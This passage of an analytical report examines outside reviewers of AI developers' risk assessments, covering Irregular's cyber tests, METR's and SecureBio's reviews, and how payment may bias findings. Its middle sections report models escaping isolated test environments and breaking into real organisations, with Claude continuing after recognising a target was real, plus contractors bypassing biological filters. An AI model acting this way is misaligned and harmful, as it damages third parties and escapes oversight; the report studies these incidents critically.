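Irregular's scores support the High rating. OpenAI relied on its own tests for the claim that GPT-5.5 was not Critical. In those tests, the model spent days at a time searching widely used, well-defended software. It found credible leads but never built a complete working attack. GPT-5.5 also passed 14 of OpenAI's 15 exercises on simulated networks, but OpenAI gave this result less weight because the model did worse at finding and exploiting new flaws.

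Irregular's section doesn't mention the Critical threshold. A reviewer of the whole argument might have asked whether attackers with more money and patience would also have failed, which tests on imaginary companies can't show. The reviewer might also have asked whether well-defended software is the right standard when so many victims have poor defences, a question no score can settle.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, also tested GPT-5.5. The model beat earlier GPT models on set challenges, but experts who probed it by hand saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. Irregular, whose clients are the developers, gave the more worrying account. The two organizations used different tests and compared GPT-5.5 with different models, so the disagreement may be superficial, but Irregular's section doesn't seem written to make its client's model look harmless.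 Security companies can also benefit from alarming results, since developers worried about hacking have more reason to hire them.

### The missing cyber argument

No cybersecurity contractor appears to have publicly called a developer's cyber threat model inadequate. Irregular's published findings are about what AI models can do, and the criticism of developers' reasoning comes from people who aren't cybersecurity contractors.

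Much of that criticism is about Anthropic leaving cyber misuse out of the core threat models in its 2026 risk reports. thezvi calls this odd. The blogger understands the argument that cyber attacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice. rud.is argues that cyber drove more of the changes in the August report than anything else did, even though it had no chapter or rating of its own.

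In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing models with their cyber safeguards switched off and had deliberately given them internet access. Some of the models acted against real people and organisations. Mainly because of this, Anthropic raised its rating for harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had also held its Mythos 5 model back from general release because it was so much better at hacking, and then released it as Fable 5, with stronger filters.

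Cyber danger changed a rating and delayed a release, but neither report traces that danger from a type of attacker to the resulting damage and a rating. A contractor could test Claude's hacking thoroughly and still find no conclusion about cyber misuse in those reports to dispute. OpenAI has a cyber threshold, so a contractor could at least dispute its claim that a model falls below it.

### Break-ins during Irregular's tests

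In the spring of 2026, models in Irregular's tests broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic published the first public account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

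All six runs involved a test environment belonging to Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, it gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, 15 real systems ran malicious software that Claude had published.

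Three more developers then disclosed break-ins in Irregular's tests. The accounts come from OpenAI (2026), *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026), and *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

| Developer | Disclosed | What its models broke into | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organisations | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular |
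| OpenAI | 4 August | One website | A misconfigured test environment at Irregular |
| Meta | 5 August | One company | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies | The same issue, according to Irregular |

These figures add up to eight, but models from several developers attacked the same website, so there may have been as few as three separate victims. Irregular has not published a total.

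In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models got out of their environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. In the AISI incident, AISI had connected its models to the internet on purpose, whereas in Irregular's tests the connection was open by mistake.

### What each party said about responsibility

Irregular ran the environment for all four developers, but Anthropic wrote the prompt that wrongly described it in Anthropic's runs. Anthropic said that neither company had known about the open connection, and that either could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely by checking the environment beforehand and watching the logs. Anthropic decided to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Fortune (2026) attributed the open connection to a misconfiguration by Irregular, and Meta said the same about its own case.

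By the end of August, Anthropic had changed its account in two ways. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it described what it had earlier called a misunderstanding as a misconfiguration inside a third party's environment, and said its own internal security had not contributed. It also judged Claude more harshly. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. In August, it named two likely alignment failures: the models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm there to finish a narrow task.

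The four runs behind the most serious incident fit this harsher view. In each, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. A later research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, so they are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

Irregular has mostly explained the incidents as errors in setting up the test. In August, it said that an imaginary company's name matched a real website because of human oversight, and that internet access had been on unintentionally. At a later event in London, Lahav said that someone had failed to set up the isolation controls as intended, and he blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Time pressure is plausible when a firm has two or three days to run thousands of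 simulations. If the developers' release schedules set those deadlines, the developers are partly responsible.

It is still unclear who should have noticed the break-ins. Anthropic discovered them about three months after the first one and only then told Irregular. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone at either company had seen unusual traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. He complained in September that Anthropic's first reply had not addressed this. METR was still investigating Anthropic's incidents in October, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide).

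### A contractor with its own stake

Irregular's job is to tell developers, and through them the public, how dangerous a model's hacking is. Since the incidents, it has also had to defend its own conduct, and its August account shows how the two tasks can get mixed up.

Irregular wrote that the developers' disclosures all concerned one underlying issue from a single test scenario and were "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic had already reported that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents, and that no outsider could check Irregular's account because it gave no dates or criteria for judging the fixes. The article is unfair to Irregular in saying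 that the company did not disclose whether it had notified the victims, because Irregular wrote that they had been notified.

Irregular also said it had waited until all the relevant clients had commented publicly. But Google did not confirm its case until September, although Irregular says it informed the developers concerned in late July, according to Constantin. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular had earlier declined to say whether any other clients were affected. Perhaps Irregular was right to let Google speak for itself, but people who read Irregular's account in August could not have learned from it that a fourth developer was involved, and would reasonably have assumed that every affected client had come forward.

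The conflict also affects judgements about risk. Irregular argued that the website incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model, because the site was so poorly secured that most leading models could easily have broken into it. This may be true, and it also makes Irregular's mistake look less serious. But if most leading models can easily break into a badly secured company, OpenAI's test for Critical, which concerns well-defended systems, leaves out many potential victims.

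The break-ins also bear on Irregular's statement in April that weak operational security limited GPT-5.5's usefulness in real attacks. When Anthropic first contacted two of the three organisations Claude had broken into, neither had noticed the intrusion. Claude is a different model and six runs are very few, but a reviewer with no stake would want to ask whether developers now underestimate attacks on ordinary companies. Irregular has a reason not to ask this, because its own error produced the evidence, though there is no sign that it has softened a finding as a result.

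Irregular's clients are in a similar position. A developer that blamed Irregular too publicly would invite questions about why it had not checked the environment itself, and Irregular would draw similar attention by criticising the developer's reasoning. Both can therefore be comfortable blaming a configuration error that is now fixed. Anthropic's harsher description of Claude in August is some evidence against this, because it went beyond the explanation least embarrassing to the company.

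Irregular also has a stake in the rules for future tests. Lahav argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, as does AISI, which had its own incident. They may well be right, since real attackers use the internet. Anthropic has nevertheless made isolation from the internet the default for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It also wants them to confirm that every challenge is solvable, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it outside the test. Irregular would therefore have to stop setting models impossible goals, at least in its tests for Anthropic.

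Irregular is preparing a white paper on how to run such tests safely, and OpenAI has said it looks forward to taking part. The firm knows better than most what can go wrong, but it would also be helping to set the standard by which others judge its mistake. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how another tester responded to its own incident. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, added monitoring during runs, reconsidered how it designs its tests, and resumed most of its work only around the start of October. Irregular has promised better monitoring and more manual review but has given no dates. Investors don't seem to have been put off, since Globes published *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) less than a week after Google's disclosure.

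In October 2026, the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It sets out ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, so it covers both contractors and developers. The practices include keeping evidence, notifying the government and sharing information with the public. Because all ten are voluntary, a contractor can still decide how much to publish about its own mistakes.

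## Verdicts on developers' complete risk arguments

Two nonprofits have judged parts of the arguments in Anthropic's risk reports, which discuss biological weapons and automated research at length but have no chapter on cyber attacks. SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological part of one report. METR reviewed the section on automated research and development (R&D) in the February 2026 report, and its verdict is better documented than SecureBio's.

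### SecureBio's review

SecureBio appears to be the only biosecurity contractor to have publicly reviewed a developer's finished risk argument. The outside critics of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 cite this review as an example to follow. They say it shows that an assessor who sees all the non-public data behind a risk rating, and gets answers to follow-up questions, can draw public conclusions about the danger. They don't state SecureBio's verdict, the date of the review, whether Anthropic paid for it, or which risk report it covered, so their description is no evidence either way on whether SecureBio was lenient with Anthropic.

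Under its published rules for assessments, SecureBio may ask a company to cover its costs or may refuse money, but it may never take a fee that depends on the results. It must disclose in each public report which arrangement applied. Developers can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information but can't make it hide unfavourable findings, and it promises to publish corrections if it finds errors or changes its mind.

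SecureBio wrote these rules for tests of models, and they protect a review of a written argument less well. A tester can ask for the model with its filters off and observe its behaviour directly, while someone reviewing an argument mostly sees the evidence that the developer thought relevant. SecureBio complains in its policy essay *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that companies often define the scope of testing themselves and are not obliged to act on what reviewers find.

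### The biological argument

In February, Anthropic relied mostly on its safeguards to rate the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". It gave the same rating for its next big model, Claude Mythos Preview, although that model had probably crossed CB-1 and could save even experts substantial time, according to hugobowne's digest of its system card. If the model was more dangerous, Anthropic must have credited its safeguards with offsetting the added danger.

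A biosecurity firm is qualified to check only part of this argument. Its scientists can judge whether the model knows enough to help an attacker and how long the attacker would need that help. On the second point, thezvi agrees with Anthropic that sustained help probably raises the risk more than a single conversation does, but adds that one conversation could also help a lot if the attacker is missing only a few pieces of knowledge. However, the argument's weak point turned out to be whether the filters were running on all of Anthropic's traffic, which biologists have no special ability to check.

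The argument about novel weapons needs more biological judgement. According to thezvi, Anthropic multiplies three estimates in the August report for each group that might try to develop such a weapon.

| Step | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|
| The group makes a serious attempt | 1% to 10% |
| The attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19 | 1% to 10% |
| Someone uses or accidentally releases the weapon within a decade | 5% to 20% |

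Multiplying the low figures gives one in 200,000 per group, and multiplying the high figures gives one in 500. Anthropic's range for the total risk is apparently one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade. Both ends are ten times the single-group figure, so Anthropic seems to be assuming about ten groups.

thezvi thinks several of these numbers are too low. Anthropic itself believes that the first step is probably already happening, and large states with a realistic hope of success would surely try more often than 1% to 10% of the time. The blogger also finds the estimate for accidental release hard to square with the history of laboratory accidents. The second row is the one that an AI model would change most directly, and a biosecurity reviewer could say something useful about it. If a model made success five times as likely, the total would also be five times as high, which is a small change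 compared with the 400-fold gap between Anthropic's own low and high figures. A reviewer could therefore disagree with Anthropic substantially about uplift and still end up inside its range.

### Eleven months without filters

On human-feedback platforms, people talk to a model and rate its answers, and developers train the model on the results. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on any of its traffic from these platforms. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access, and the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find the conversations without going back to the raw transcripts.

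Anthropic left the vetting of these people to outside vendors, many of which had no screening that would have stopped even a CB-1 attacker. It now thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red teamer. The February report had not treated the platforms as a possible source of risk. In August, Anthropic raised its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low".

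The correction means that Anthropic was more confident in February than it should have been, but it's unclear by how much because, as thezvi points out, Anthropic doesn't seem to have a strict definition of either term.

Anthropic then looked for misuse by having Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything people had typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations might have been useful for harm as well as for legitimate work.

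This check was weakest at the point where Anthropic says an attacker could have got in. If staff drew their 30 transcripts from the 378, they had about an 8% chance of picking a malicious one if there was only one, and about a one in three chance of picking at least one if there were five. They would also have had to recognise it, and a malicious red teamer's questions would look much like those of the other red teamers.

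Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This fits its assumption that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. But the 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each, so a contractor could have collected dozens of answers in many short conversations. Anthropic is probably still right that nothing terrible happened, since very few people want to make a biological weapon. Anthropic also says finding the gap makes it more likely that other gaps exist.

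The same platforms had another problem. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out. thezvi concludes that if someone claims to have beaten Anthropic's filters, there is a good chance they went around them instead of finding a jailbreak.

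### Whether a reviewer could have caught the gap

The Next Web describes the gap in detail and the critics describe SecureBio's review, but neither mentions both. When SecureBio did the work and which report it read determine what it could have known.

If SecureBio reviewed the February report before Anthropic found the gap, neither of them knew about it. Seeing all the data behind the rating would not have helped, because Anthropic had not used this traffic to reach the rating. If the review continued after the discovery, whether SecureBio knew depends on whether Anthropic told it. If SecureBio reviewed the August report, it could have read about the gap there. Leaving out the gap would suggest reluctance only if SecureBio knew about it and chose not to mention it, and there is no evidence of that.

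A persistent reviewer might have found the gap without being told. Anthropic listed its controls on exemptions from the filters among its safeguards, so a reviewer could have asked for every category of traffic the filters did not cover, and for the logs of each. Anthropic would then have had to explain why one category had no logs. A reviewer that didn't think to ask would have lacked thoroughness, which is a different fault from being afraid to criticise a client. If SecureBio published its questions and Anthropic's answers, outsiders could see whether it had asked.

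### METR's objections to the automated-research argument

On 8 May, METR (2026) published its review of the February report. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. The second finding makes the verdict adverse, even though METR accepted the rating.

Anthropic had argued that AI research can serve as an early proxy for research in other fields because it is the field Anthropic understands best. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because the model could not easily replace Anthropic's entry-level researchers, and that the danger from automated research in any field was therefore very low. The claim about entry-level researchers depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

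METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the updated and longer account, explains that the survey's answer options were too coarse. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the results would have looked the same whether all 16 put the chance at 40% or at 1%.

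Five of the 16 employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. Because Anthropic selectively followed up on worrying answers, employees who had underestimated the model were not prompted to reconsider. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

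The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic introduced the survey as one of its main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher level of danger, and the label on the key table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR was also generally sceptical of people's own estimates of how much AI changes their work, after running randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity.

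The argument also had problems beyond its survey questions. AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. That would fall short of full automation but could speed up AI progress enormously, which is the danger Anthropic was worried about. METR also wanted an argument for the claim that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research.

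This last claim matters for biology because Anthropic's proxy would give no warning if models could automate some part of weapons research before they could automate AI research. METR thought the proxy was probably sound but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacks expertise in biological weapons and cybersecurity. It also did not review the report's chemical and biological sections, which it acknowledged might supply the missing argument. Dividing a risk report among specialists can leave claims that connect two fields, like this one, without a qualified reviewer.

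### Why METR still agreed with the rating

METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's original report if it had seen only the evidence in that report. But METR had also tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also sent METR non-public material, including examples of the model's mistakes, which made the risk look somewhat lower.

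METR grades an objection as "significant" if it creates real uncertainty but doesn't overturn the main conclusion, and as "critical" if it makes METR disagree with that conclusion. METR gave no critical grades because it already had good outside reasons to accept the rating, and it says it might have given some otherwise. A reviewer using this scale months after a release will tend to be milder than one deciding beforehand, because an obviously dangerous model would probably have caused visible trouble by then.

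The delay also made the verdict less useful. METR began its official review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and finished both versions of the review on 27 April. By the time the public could read METR's objections to the argument about Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a considerably more capable model, Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covers.

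### What changed in the updated version

METR wrote one review of the report as it stood and another that assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections. It recommends that readers use the original review. The main difference concerns Anthropic's statement that none of the 16 employees believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Anthropic had counted one of the five employees it contacted as a "no", although that person had never directly answered the question.

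METR dropped this significant objection and one minor one from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text, which required little more than a new sentence. METR kept its objections to the answer options, the reliability of the survey and the neglect of partial automation, since Anthropic would have needed new evidence or a better argument to answer them.

Anthropic's August report also uses other evidence. According to thezvi, one test measures how many of Anthropic's past technical problems a model can trace to their root cause. Mythos 5 managed 50.3% and an unreleased internal model 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The report also examines whether AI is speeding up robotics, biotechnology and several other fields, which is closer to the comparison METR asked for. However, the 10% estimate for robotics came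 from one interview. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", with less confidence than before. METR's review may have prompted some of these changes, but Anthropic had its own reasons to replace tests that had become too easy for its models.

### Anthropic's control over publication

METR and Anthropic had a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could ask for redactions, which METR could then disclose, but Anthropic asked for none. Anthropic also had a general right to veto the whole review, and METR says it wants to remove that right from future arrangements.

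Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, but it allowed METR to say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. If Anthropic had used the veto, people would have noticed that the review never appeared. This probably made the veto much harder to use, and the review that was published was unflattering. A contractor that had to keep its engagement secret would not have this protection, and an outsider counting published verdicts would never know that one was missing.

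METR had worked with Anthropic on earlier reports. Anthropic (2025) showed METR and an internal review team all the text it had removed from the public version of its 2025 pilot risk report and asked both whether the removals were appropriate. In a later review, METR saw five redacted passages and got answers to more than two dozen questions. The February section had no marked redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

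### Why these two reviews can't show what payment does

METR's policy in the past has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. SecureBio sometimes takes payment, but comparing the two would not show whether METR's policy explains the bluntness of its review, even with information on SecureBio's verdict and funding.

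The two organisations judged different arguments. Anthropic's case on automated research depended mainly on a survey with obvious flaws, whereas its biological case drew on years of tests, trials with people and red teaming. An unpaid reviewer might well have been kinder about the biology, and a paid one might have been just as hard on the survey. METR also specialises in measuring how well AI does research, so it was unusually well prepared to spot the flaws in the section on automated research.

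Their histories with Anthropic differ too. SecureBio helped build several of the tests in Anthropic's biological assessments, so it had some of its own work to defend. METR also has some ties to the company. According to thezvi, one of its staff red teamed Anthropic's system for monitoring its own models and found several new weaknesses. Both organisations need Anthropic's cooperation to do their work, whether or not it pays them.

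Measuring how payment affects reviews would require giving the same section, access and deadline to several paid and several unpaid reviewers with similar expertise. Anthropic could do this fairly cheaply with one chapter of its next risk report. Even with only two reviewers, outsiders would learn more if both reviewed the same chapter than if each reviewed a different one, because they could ask why only one had mentioned a particular flaw.

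### Critics whom nobody hired

The outside critics of Claude Mythos 5.1 used only public evidence. They agreed with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they were highly concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. For other dangers, such as models acting on their own, Anthropic had given outsiders a nearly final version to examine. Anthropic might have arranged a biological review without disclosing it, but the public would not have benefited from that.

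They also objected to the evidence. Anthropic's conclusion depended heavily on the subjective judgement of a few experts, and the company had apparently introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May. One existing test involves modelling and designing RNA sequences. People could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The critics valued the tokens at $50 and a scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, which made a person's time on the task worth $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times the cost of the tokens.

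The critics themselves estimate that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, perhaps because they also counted the processor. Either way, the model might have scored higher with a bigger budget. The objection is useful because Anthropic could answer it by rerunning the test with more tokens and publishing the results.

Critics whom the developer hasn't hired can be frank, but they can't check unpublished evidence. The critics of Mythos 5.1 could reasonably agree that the public evidence suggested the model was below CB-2, but they couldn't know whether Anthropic's unpublished evidence did too. The blogger thezvi had the same limitation with the August report. thezvi accepted "low, but not negligible" as a reasonable summary of the biological risk for now, but complained that Anthropic had changed its standard after tests of Mythos 5 seemed to show a good deal of uplift. On misaligned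 models, thezvi found Anthropic's arguments weaker than expected and leaned towards a rating of "medium" instead of "low".

Anthropic's own model had more access than any other reviewer. The company let a copy of Claude Mythos 5 search internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft section of the August report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. Claude finished in 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. It disclosed its conflict of interest and called the section candid and largely faithful, but criticised one passage as too reassuring and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident.

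Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, though it admitted it would have addressed two in more detail with more time. Claude has no contract to lose, so its frankness is weak evidence of how a firm would behave. But Claude could compare the draft with the company's internal record, which neither METR nor the bloggers could do. An outside reviewer with the same access might have made similar objections.

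The table lists the known verdicts on Anthropic's arguments as of early October 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have added another by requiring a review of the August report.

| Reviewer | Paid by Anthropic? | Question | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Unclear; its rules allow either and require disclosure | Is the chemical and biological part of a risk report sound? | Not given by the critics who cite the review |
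| METR, original review | No, going by its past policy | Does the February report show that the risk from automated R&D is very low? | Rating probably right, evidence inadequate |
| METR, updated review | No, going by its past policy | The same, assuming Anthropic makes the expected corrections | Same verdict, with two fewer objections |
| Outside critics of Mythos 5.1 | No known payment | Does the model fall short of CB-2? | Probably, but the testing is too shallow for stronger models and lacks an outside check |
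| thezvi | No known payment | Are the August report's ratings reasonable? | Yes for biology and automated R&D; perhaps too low for misalignment |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic's own model | Does a draft section misstate or omit what Anthropic knew? | Largely faithful, but too reassuring in one place and too heavily redacted |

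## How reviewers are paid and what payment does to findings

Developers pay outside reviewers in several ways, and one organisation often receives more than one kind of payment. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors either direct payment or subsidised use of its models, and some decline it. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results, and SecureBio has the same rule. This rules out the most direct way to buy a favourable finding, but money might still influence reviewers who will receive it whatever they find.

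### Fees, costs and free access

Security firms and consultancies work for fees. Irregular (2025) announced "millions" in annual revenue but gave no figure for any contract, and the price of Deloitte's work for Anthropic doesn't appear to be public either. Contract terms may partly explain why these figures aren't disclosed. According to excerpts OpenAI has published from its agreements with assessors, the terms of those agreements are confidential, so an assessor would apparently need permission to reveal its fee.

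OpenAI covered SecureBio's costs for testing GPT-5.5. The disclosure rule SecureBio follows doesn't require it to say how much a client paid. Even when an organisation only recovers its costs, the client is still paying part of its staff's salaries.

METR has generally refused fees, but it accepts computing credits, which are worth money, and free model access, which is worth even more to METR because it can't do its work without it.

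### Grants

Philanthropists pay for much of the work that no developer commissions. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, gave SecureBio $37,000 to measure how well a group of experts working together would do on the Virology Capabilities Test (*SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, 2025). It also lists grants of $18,550 for an online dashboard of AI models' biology scores, $4 million over three years for general support, and $3.43 million for a programme that looks for new pandemics by sequencing genetic material. SecureBio also has government contracts, including one it won as part of a consortium working for the European Commission (SecureBio, 2026).

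Some grants come indirectly from the developers. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and those companies helped finance its AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* credits the fund with supporting both the Virology Capabilities Test and the bacterial threat prompts that Nemesys Insights developed, but doesn't give the amounts. Nemesys had no developer as a client for its pilot, but developers' money probably helped pay for it.

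When developers pay for research through a shared fund, no single developer has much influence over a result, but the industry has some influence over which questions anyone can afford to study. Every developer benefits from a better virology test, while a search for traffic that one company's filters don't cover could embarrass that company and help the others very little.

The Forum has also given up some control over publishing the results of a laboratory study that it funds with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit. The study compares novices who have an AI model with novices who have only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts reviews the results, and its review determines whether and when they are published. The board's purpose is to keep dangerous information from spreading, but it also means that the companies paying for the study don't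 make the publication decision alone.

### The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio

In 2026, the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million, more than twice the total of the four Open Philanthropy grants. The money is for SecureBio's Detection division, which sequences samples from wastewater and nasal swabs to catch outbreaks early. The division takes fourteen days to get a usable result after collecting a sample, and wants to cut that to three.

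The Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and the two have almost identical boards. SecureBio's AI team tests OpenAI's models. When SecureBio announced the grant, it said that the money may fund only Detection, that the AI team has separate leadership, budgets and deliverables, and that the grant does not limit what any part of SecureBio may research, publish or say.

These terms prevent OpenAI from directing the AI team, but the team can still know that its colleagues would like another grant. The best available evidence on whether this affects its findings comes from April 2026, when SecureBio had been discussing the grant for months and was still waiting for an answer. Its AI team was also testing GPT-5.5, with OpenAI paying the costs. Despite these two financial reasons not to report an embarrassing result, SecureBio published its finding that many of the model's refusals gave away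 much of the answer. Nobody had asked it to judge OpenAI's argument that GPT-5.5 was below Critical, so the episode can't show how it would have handled that.

SecureBio also has a financial reason to report alarming findings. In the same announcement, it argues for faster detection by citing its own finding that leading AI models now score higher than every human expert it has tested. Worrying results from the AI team therefore help Detection raise money. This incentive could offset any wish to please OpenAI, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

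Apollo Research tests models for deception and scheming. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the firm generally charges a fair market price for its work but refuses separate grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Under the same rule, SecureBio would probably have had to turn down the $17.2 million, unless it treated the Foundation and the company as unrelated. That would have removed a conflict of interest but meant a slower pandemic warning system, and it's not obvious that this would have been better.

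The conflict of interest could also become more direct, because the Foundation's next grants may go to the people who test and evaluate AI models. OpenAI says the Foundation wants to support independent work of this kind.

### Venture capital

Irregular has raised $80 million from investors. CTech, an Israeli business news site, reports that Sequoia invested $30 million in a first round and joined a second of about $50 million a few weeks later. The other investors in the second round included Redpoint, Swish Ventures and Assaf Rappaport, head of the security company Wiz. If "millions" in revenue meant less than ten million, the $80 million was at least eight times Irregular's annual revenue.

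Irregular's investors will do well only if the company grows a great deal. They don't obviously need it to be lenient, since a security company can profit from a reputation for finding frightening problems. But they need it to keep its customers, and only a few companies build the most capable models.

The table shows the main kinds of money and what is known about the amounts.

| Kind of money | Recipient and source | Published figure |
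|---|---|---|
| Fees | Irregular, from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers | Total revenue only, "millions" a year |
| Fees | Deloitte, presumably from Anthropic | None known |
| Recovered costs | SecureBio, from OpenAI for GPT-5.5 | None known |
| Free access and credits | METR, from developers | None known |
| Philanthropic grants | SecureBio, from Open Philanthropy | About $7.5 million in four grants |
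| Industry fund | SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, from the AI Safety Fund | None known |
| Foundation linked to a developer | SecureBio's Detection division, from the OpenAI Foundation | $17.2 million |
| Venture capital | Irregular, from Sequoia, Redpoint and others | $80 million |

Most of the grants and investments have published amounts, while the payments for reviewing a particular developer's models don't.

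### How a fixed fee can still bias a finding

The client usually chooses the reviewer, and honest experts disagree. Righetti put the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at 1.0%, while his reviewers put it at 0.6%. A developer that knew their views could hire the reviewers instead of Righetti and get a milder verdict, even if everyone gave their honest opinion. There is no evidence that a developer has picked a biosecurity or cyber reviewer this way, but such evidence would be hard to find because the developer would only have to read what each candidate had already published.

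The client also sets the scope of the review. When preparing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI estimated the worst case by retraining it to be as dangerous as possible. It asked outside assessors to review those experiments rather than run their own, which was reasonable because few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment. The review led OpenAI to change its retraining process, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Still, the assessors were working from OpenAI's experiments, and a paid reviewer who wants to go further has to persuade the client to pay for more work.

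A reviewer can also favour the client without noticing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Max Bazerman and co-authors suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Reviewers of AI models make many small judgements where this could happen, such as whether a half-answer counts as a refusal, whether a gap in an argument is serious, and whether a puzzling result deserves another day of testing. A reviewer who knows the developer's staff and finds them sensible could give them the benefit of the doubt each time and sincerely believe the result was fair.

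A reviewer paid by someone other than the developer may still be biased. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants rated companies on behalf of investors. Their ratings leaned towards the paying investor's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating. By the same reasoning, a reviewer funded by philanthropists who worry about AI might lean towards finding danger, and knowledgeable readers would be a useful check on both that reviewer and one paid by the developer.

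### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that changing a reviewer's incentives can change the findings comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Under rules meant to prevent collusion, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, had to be recertified every two years, and could lose its licence for a false report. Even so, regulators, auditors and plant operators all told researchers that the audits were unreliable.

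Duflo and colleagues took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half under a new system for two years. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
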